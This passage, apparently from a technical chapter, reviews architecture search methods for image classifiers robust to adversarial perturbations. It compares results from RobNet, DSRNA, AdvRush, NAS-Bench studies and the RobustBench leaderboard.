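Dooley and colleagues note that their results may not hold for other datasets or definitions of fairness. They also warn against treating a smaller statistical gap as a reason to deploy face recognition, because whether a system should exist is a separate question.

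## Searching for robust architectures

A search can favor robust architectures by including robustness in its score. The simplest way is to use a weighted average of clean and robust accuracy. Suppose candidate A has 95% clean accuracy and 40% under attack, while candidate B has 93% and 48%. With equal weights, B scores higher, 70.5 to 67.5. If robust accuracy has a weight of only 0.1, A scores higher, 89.5 to 88.5. The people who set up the search have to choose this weight, the attack and epsilon, and each choice can change which candidate scores highest.

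The new score also takes far more computation. Adversarial training with seven-step PGD calculates seven gradients to alter each batch of images and an eighth to update the weights, so it takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. At that rate, the AmoebaNet search would have taken about 25,000 GPU-days instead of 3,150. If calculating a gradient takes three times as much computation as classifying an image, a 20-step attack also multiplies the computation needed to score each validation image by about 60.

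### A controller rewarded for robustness

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) reports an early search of this kind. The search used nearly the same controller and search space as NASNet, but with a single cell design for both the normal and reduction cells, and seven combinations per cell instead of five. Each candidate trained for 10 epochs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, and an attack altered half of every batch. The reward was accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8/255.

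A control run of the same search used clean accuracy as the reward, and its winner received the same adversarial training. The network from the robust search was 17% more accurate under PGD, even though it was smaller, with 3.5 million weights compared with the control's 4.9 million.

Cubuk and colleagues also compared the searched network with an adversarially trained one that Madry and colleagues had published the same year. Accuracy under PGD was 50.1% for the searched network and 50.0% for Madry's, while clean accuracy was 93.2% and 87.3%. Unlike Cubuk and colleagues, Madry and colleagues trained only on adversarial images, so this comparison is weaker evidence about architecture than the control. The 50% figures are probably too high, since the public leaderboard RobustBench lists a network from Madry and colleagues' paper at 44.0% under AutoAttack.

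Across 9,360 of the candidates trained during the search, robust accuracy correlated strongly with clean accuracy but only weakly with the number of weights. Among candidates with more than 85% clean accuracy, robust accuracy still varied over a range of 22 points, so the search could select for robustness among accurate networks. One of the winning cells was longer and narrower than the cells from earlier searches for accuracy, which fits Pang and colleagues' view that wide, shallow cells are easier to attack.

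In the same paper, every ImageNet network lost between 10 and 25 points of accuracy under FGSM with a change of 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, a fifth of the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. Ordinary NASNet-A, with no defence, lost less than two Inception networks that had undergone adversarial training, but those two were much more robust against larger changes. The result mostly shows that training against large changes doesn't necessarily help against tiny ones.

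Cubuk and colleagues explain why even tiny changes to an image can reduce accuracy. A small attack usually works by raising the second-highest score above the highest. Many images have nearly equal top two scores, and the share with a gap below a small threshold grows in proportion to the threshold. If 1% of images have a gap under 0.1, about 2% have one under 0.2. Doubling a very small epsilon should therefore roughly double the loss of accuracy, and it did so for every ImageNet network they tested with FGSM. A better architecture can reduce the loss at a given epsilon but apparently doesn't change how the loss grows with epsilon.

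### RobNet: one adversarially trained supernet

A supernet spreads the cost of adversarial training over many candidates. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, used one to study which wiring patterns go with robustness. Their cell has 14 possible connections, and each can carry a separable convolution, a skip connection, both or neither. That gives 4¹⁴, or about 270 million, cells. The procedure was:

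1. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, pick a random candidate from the supernet.
2. Attack that candidate with seven-step PGD, and train its shared weights on the altered images.
3. After training, draw 1,000 random candidates and fine-tune each for three epochs, again with adversarial training.
4. Attack each candidate with PGD on validation images, and record its accuracy.

Robust accuracy averaged 50.3%, with a long tail of much weaker networks. Guo and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to separate the best 300 networks from the worst 300, based on which operations each contained. It classified 98.7% of the 600 networks correctly. Nearly all of its weights were positive, so adding almost any operation raised a cell's predicted robustness. The share of possible operations that a cell uses, which they call its density, correlated strongly with robust accuracy.

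Density partly reflects size, because a denser cell usually has more convolutions and therefore more weights. To examine this, Guo and colleagues grouped cells by their number of convolutions. In the small and medium groups, cells did better when more of their convolutions were on direct connections, which link one node to the next, than on connections that skip a node. In the largest group, the placement made no clear difference.

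They built the RobNet family from these patterns and gave it the same adversarial training as several hand-designed networks. The attack in this table is 100-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Architecture | Weights | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | hand-designed | 11.2M | 78.4% | 45.1% |
| WRN-28-10 | hand-designed | 36.5M | 86.4% | 46.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | hand-designed | 7.0M | 82.7% | 47.5% |
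| RobNet-large | searched | 6.9M | 78.6% | 49.2% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | searched, then enlarged | 33.4M | 85.7% | 50.3% |
| RobNet-free | searched | 5.5M | 82.8% | 52.6% |

RobNet-free and DenseNet-121 have the same clean accuracy, so the five-point gap in their accuracy under attack is good evidence that wiring affects robustness. RobNet-free doesn't have to repeat one cell, so its search space is very large. To narrow it, Guo and colleagues measured how much an attack changes the relation between each cell's input and output, and rejected networks where this change was large in the later cells. RobNet-free's lead was smaller on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, it reached 23.9% under the same attack, compared with 22.4% for a ResNet-50.

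The study does not include a fully trained random network from the same search space as a control. One would be useful because the 1,000 random candidates scored higher on average than any hand-designed network in the table, although the candidates were evaluated on validation images and trained differently.

### Scores that need no attack

Another shortcut is to measure robustness with a formula instead of an attack. *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2020) adds a robustness term to the loss that DARTS minimises, so ordinary gradient descent can improve robustness along with accuracy.

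One version uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each pixel value. Suppose an output has sensitivities of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 to three pixels, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.01. The worst attack pushes each pixel in the harmful direction and shifts the output by (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) × 0.01 = 0.006. The search averages such sums over outputs and images and favours architectures with a small average. The calculation assumes that the sensitivities stay constant, which is reasonable only for small pixel changes.

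The second version computes a certified bound, an epsilon below which no attack can change the network's answer. It does this by passing upper and lower limits through each operation to the output. The search took four GPU-days with this score. With the Jacobian it took either 0.4 or one GPU-day, as the paper gives different figures in different places.

Hosseini and colleagues report that DSRNA reaches 97.4–97.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 60% under 100-step PGD at ε = 8/255. These figures are hard to believe. The final training they describe includes no adversarial examples, and Devaguptapu and colleagues measured 9.8% under PGD for PC-DARTS, which comes from the same search space. No entry on RobustBench has more than 95.3% clean accuracy. The certified bounds offer little support, because they average 0.0049, or about 1.2/255. The comparison with RobNet under FGSM is also unfair,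 since DSRNA was attacked at ε = 2/255 and RobNet at ε = 8/255. The paper doesn't include a test with AutoAttack, which would settle whether the reported robustness is real.

AdvRush, the search by Mok and colleagues, scores architectures by the curvature of the loss around an image. It measures this by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix H from the earlier formula), which is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most sharply. AdvRush prefers architectures with a small value, whereas Pang and colleagues think a smooth loss helps the attacker.

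Jung and colleagues tested the Jacobian and Hessian scores on all 6,466 distinct cells of NAS-Bench-201. Both scores ranked the cells' robustness well for FGSM and for other attacks with a very small epsilon. At larger epsilons the rankings no longer matched the cells' robustness, most clearly for APGD. Both scores describe the network's behavior very close to the image, and a strong attack moves further away.

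Other searches use different formulas. According to the survey *HERCULES* (2026), RACL limits an estimate of how much the output can change for a given change in the input, and REASON uses the CLEVER score, which doesn't depend on any particular attack. WsrNAS estimates robustness over a range of epsilons, which at least addresses the problem Jung and colleagues found.

### Every cell in a benchmark under attack

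When a table holds the attack results for every cell, searching for robust cells only requires looking up numbers. Jung and colleagues ran aging evolution 200 times, with up to 300 cells per run. Half the runs scored cells by clean accuracy and half by accuracy under FGSM. All the networks had ordinary training. The attacks use ε = 1/255, and the last column averages over 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

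| Score used in the search | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 94.5% | 63.3% | 40.2% | 18.1% | 56.2% |
| FGSM accuracy | 93.8% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 22.6% | 56.1% |
| Best cell for each column | 94.7% | 69.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% | 58.6% |

Changing the score raised accuracy under PGD by almost eight points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points, which is worth it. Little of the gain comes from evolution, since random search aimed at FGSM accuracy reached 46.2% under PGD, well above evolution aimed at clean accuracy.

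The APGD column is less encouraging. The search came within half a point of the best possible FGSM accuracy and stayed more than 30 points below the best possible APGD accuracy. It found cells that resist the weak attack in its score, and much of that resistance did not carry over to the strong one. (The last row takes the best cell for each column separately, so the cell with 54.0% may have poor clean accuracy.)

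Size alone doesn't explain the differences between cells, since robust accuracy also varied widely among the 408 cells of equal size.

Searching for high FGSM accuracy did not change accuracy on corrupted images. The training images had only random flips and crops, so no network was trained on any of the corruptions. The cells' rankings under different corruptions were mostly unrelated, so a cell that does well on blur may be among the worst on noise. A search for general robustness to corruption would therefore need to score cells on many kinds of corruption. Even the best cell was only about two points better than those found by searching for clean accuracy.

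### What adversarial training does to the ranking

Pang and colleagues found that adversarial training can change which architectures do best. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* repeats the exercise with adversarially trained versions of the same cells. Each cell was trained for 50 epochs, three times per dataset, for a total of about 58,000 networks. The searches below could look up to 150 cells per run. The attack is 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Local search starts from one cell and repeatedly moves to a better neighbour.

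| Search | Score used | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | clean | 77.9% | 47.0% |
| Random search | PGD | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| Aging evolution | clean | 79.1% | 47.6% |
| Aging evolution | PGD | 78.9% | 47.8% |
| Local search | clean | 79.6% | 47.8% |
| Local search | PGD | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Most robust cell overall | | 79.4% | 48.2% |

With adversarial training, evolutionary search gains 0.2 points from aiming at robustness, compared with almost eight without it. The gain is small because clean and robust accuracy rank the adversarially trained cells almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.985, so a search for either one finds cells that do well on both. The correlation covers the whole search space, including many poor cells, and the two rankings agree less well near the top.

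Across the two benchmarks, a cell's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 after adversarial training has a correlation of 0.97 with its clean accuracy after ordinary training, but only 0.38 with its accuracy under the same attack after ordinary training. The second correlation is probably low partly because the attack defeats nearly every undefended network on nearly every image, so the ranking of what remains is mostly noise. Because the first is so high, someone who plans to use adversarial training could search this space for clean accuracy as usual and lose very little.

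The most robust cells are much like those Guo and colleagues would predict. The ten best have 3×3 convolutions on most connections and a skip connection from the cell's input to its output. One missing connection makes little difference: the best cell with none missing has 48.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 48.0% for the best with one missing, 47.1% with two, 44.4% with three and 31.9% with four. Clean accuracy also falls, from 79.5% to 53.2%, so the sparse cells may simply be too small for the task.

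AdvRush reached only 33.0% accuracy under PGD here, while random search reached 47.0%. AdvRush builds on DARTS, which tends to fill cells with skip connections in this search space and reached only 21.3%. AdvRush's low accuracy may therefore be due more to its search method than to the score it uses. NASWOT, the training-free score based on patterns of active units, found a cell that reached 47.1%, about the same as random search.

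Adversarial training also changed the results on corrupted images. At the highest severity, accuracy on 14 of the 15 kinds of corruption had a rank correlation of at least 0.92 with accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The exception was reduced contrast, at −0.57, so the cells that resisted attacks best tended to do worst on low-contrast images. The other correlations are probably high partly because adversarial training is hard for small networks, and a cell with too few convolutions does badly on every test.

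### Recent searches

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training belongs inside the search. *NERO-Net* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes the architecture's own contribution hard to isolate, and that too many robust searches rely on repeated cells. It instead evolves whole convolutional networks, using ordinary training and a score that combines clean accuracy with accuracy after an attack. This takes less computation and makes the architecture's contribution easier to isolate. If a network will later undergo adversarial training, though, the correlation of 0.38 suggests that robustness measured beforehand may not last.

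Much of the other recent work tries to reduce the computation required. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes MORAS, which evolves a set of architectures that balance accuracy against robustness to several attacks, and a "bi-fidelity" search that takes less computation to evaluate such architectures. According to *NERO-Net*, some searches save time by preparing adversarial examples in advance and reusing them on every candidate. Examples made for one network often fail on another, so reusing them can make a candidate look more robust than it is. *ProARD* (2025) uses distillation to provide a wide range of robust student networks.

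### The leading defences in 2026

RobustBench ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its founding paper, *RobustBench*, justifies this choice by citing a large earlier study in which AutoAttack produced lower accuracies than almost all the original publications had reported. The leaderboard also accepts stronger attacks from outside researchers, to identify defences adapted to AutoAttack.

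A very large WideResNet, WRN-94-16, led the April 2026 standings for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. It was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. The other nine entries in the top ten were WideResNets, modified WideResNets or ensembles that contained one. No searched network appears among the architectures listed for the 98 defences. This doesn't prove that a searched network would lose, because the list includes only what researchers have submitted, and few would run a search on networks this large.

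The list does allow a rough estimate of how much everything other than architecture contributes. These entries all use the same network, WRN-70-16:

| Extra training images | Date | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2020 | 57.1% |
| Real images | 2020 | 65.9% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 64.2% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 66.1% |
| 50 million synthetic, from better diffusion models | 2023 | 70.7% |

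The first two rows come from one paper, so the nine-point gain between them is mostly due to the data. Better training methods have helped about as much or more. Without extra data, WRN-34-10 rose from 44.0% for Madry and colleagues' network to 58.0% in 2022.

Changes to the network have brought smaller gains. With 300 million synthetic images each, the larger WRN-94-16 scored 2.1 points higher than WRN-82-8. RaWideResNet-70-16, a redesign based on a study of which design choices help robustness, reached 71.1% with 50 million synthetic images, 0.4 points more than the plain WRN-70-16 with as many. RobNet-free's five-point lead over DenseNet-121 is larger than either gain, but it was measured on much smaller networks and under a weaker attack.

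The CIFAR-100 standings on RobustBench are similar. WRN-70-16 leads with 42.7% robust accuracy after training on 50 million synthetic images, and an earlier version trained without extra data reaches 30.0%.

Singh, Croce and Hein reported the most robust ImageNet networks of 2023 after adversarially training ConvNeXts and vision transformers, both designed by hand. They made one change to the architecture, using a few convolutions in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. This change also made the networks more robust to kinds of attack not used in training.
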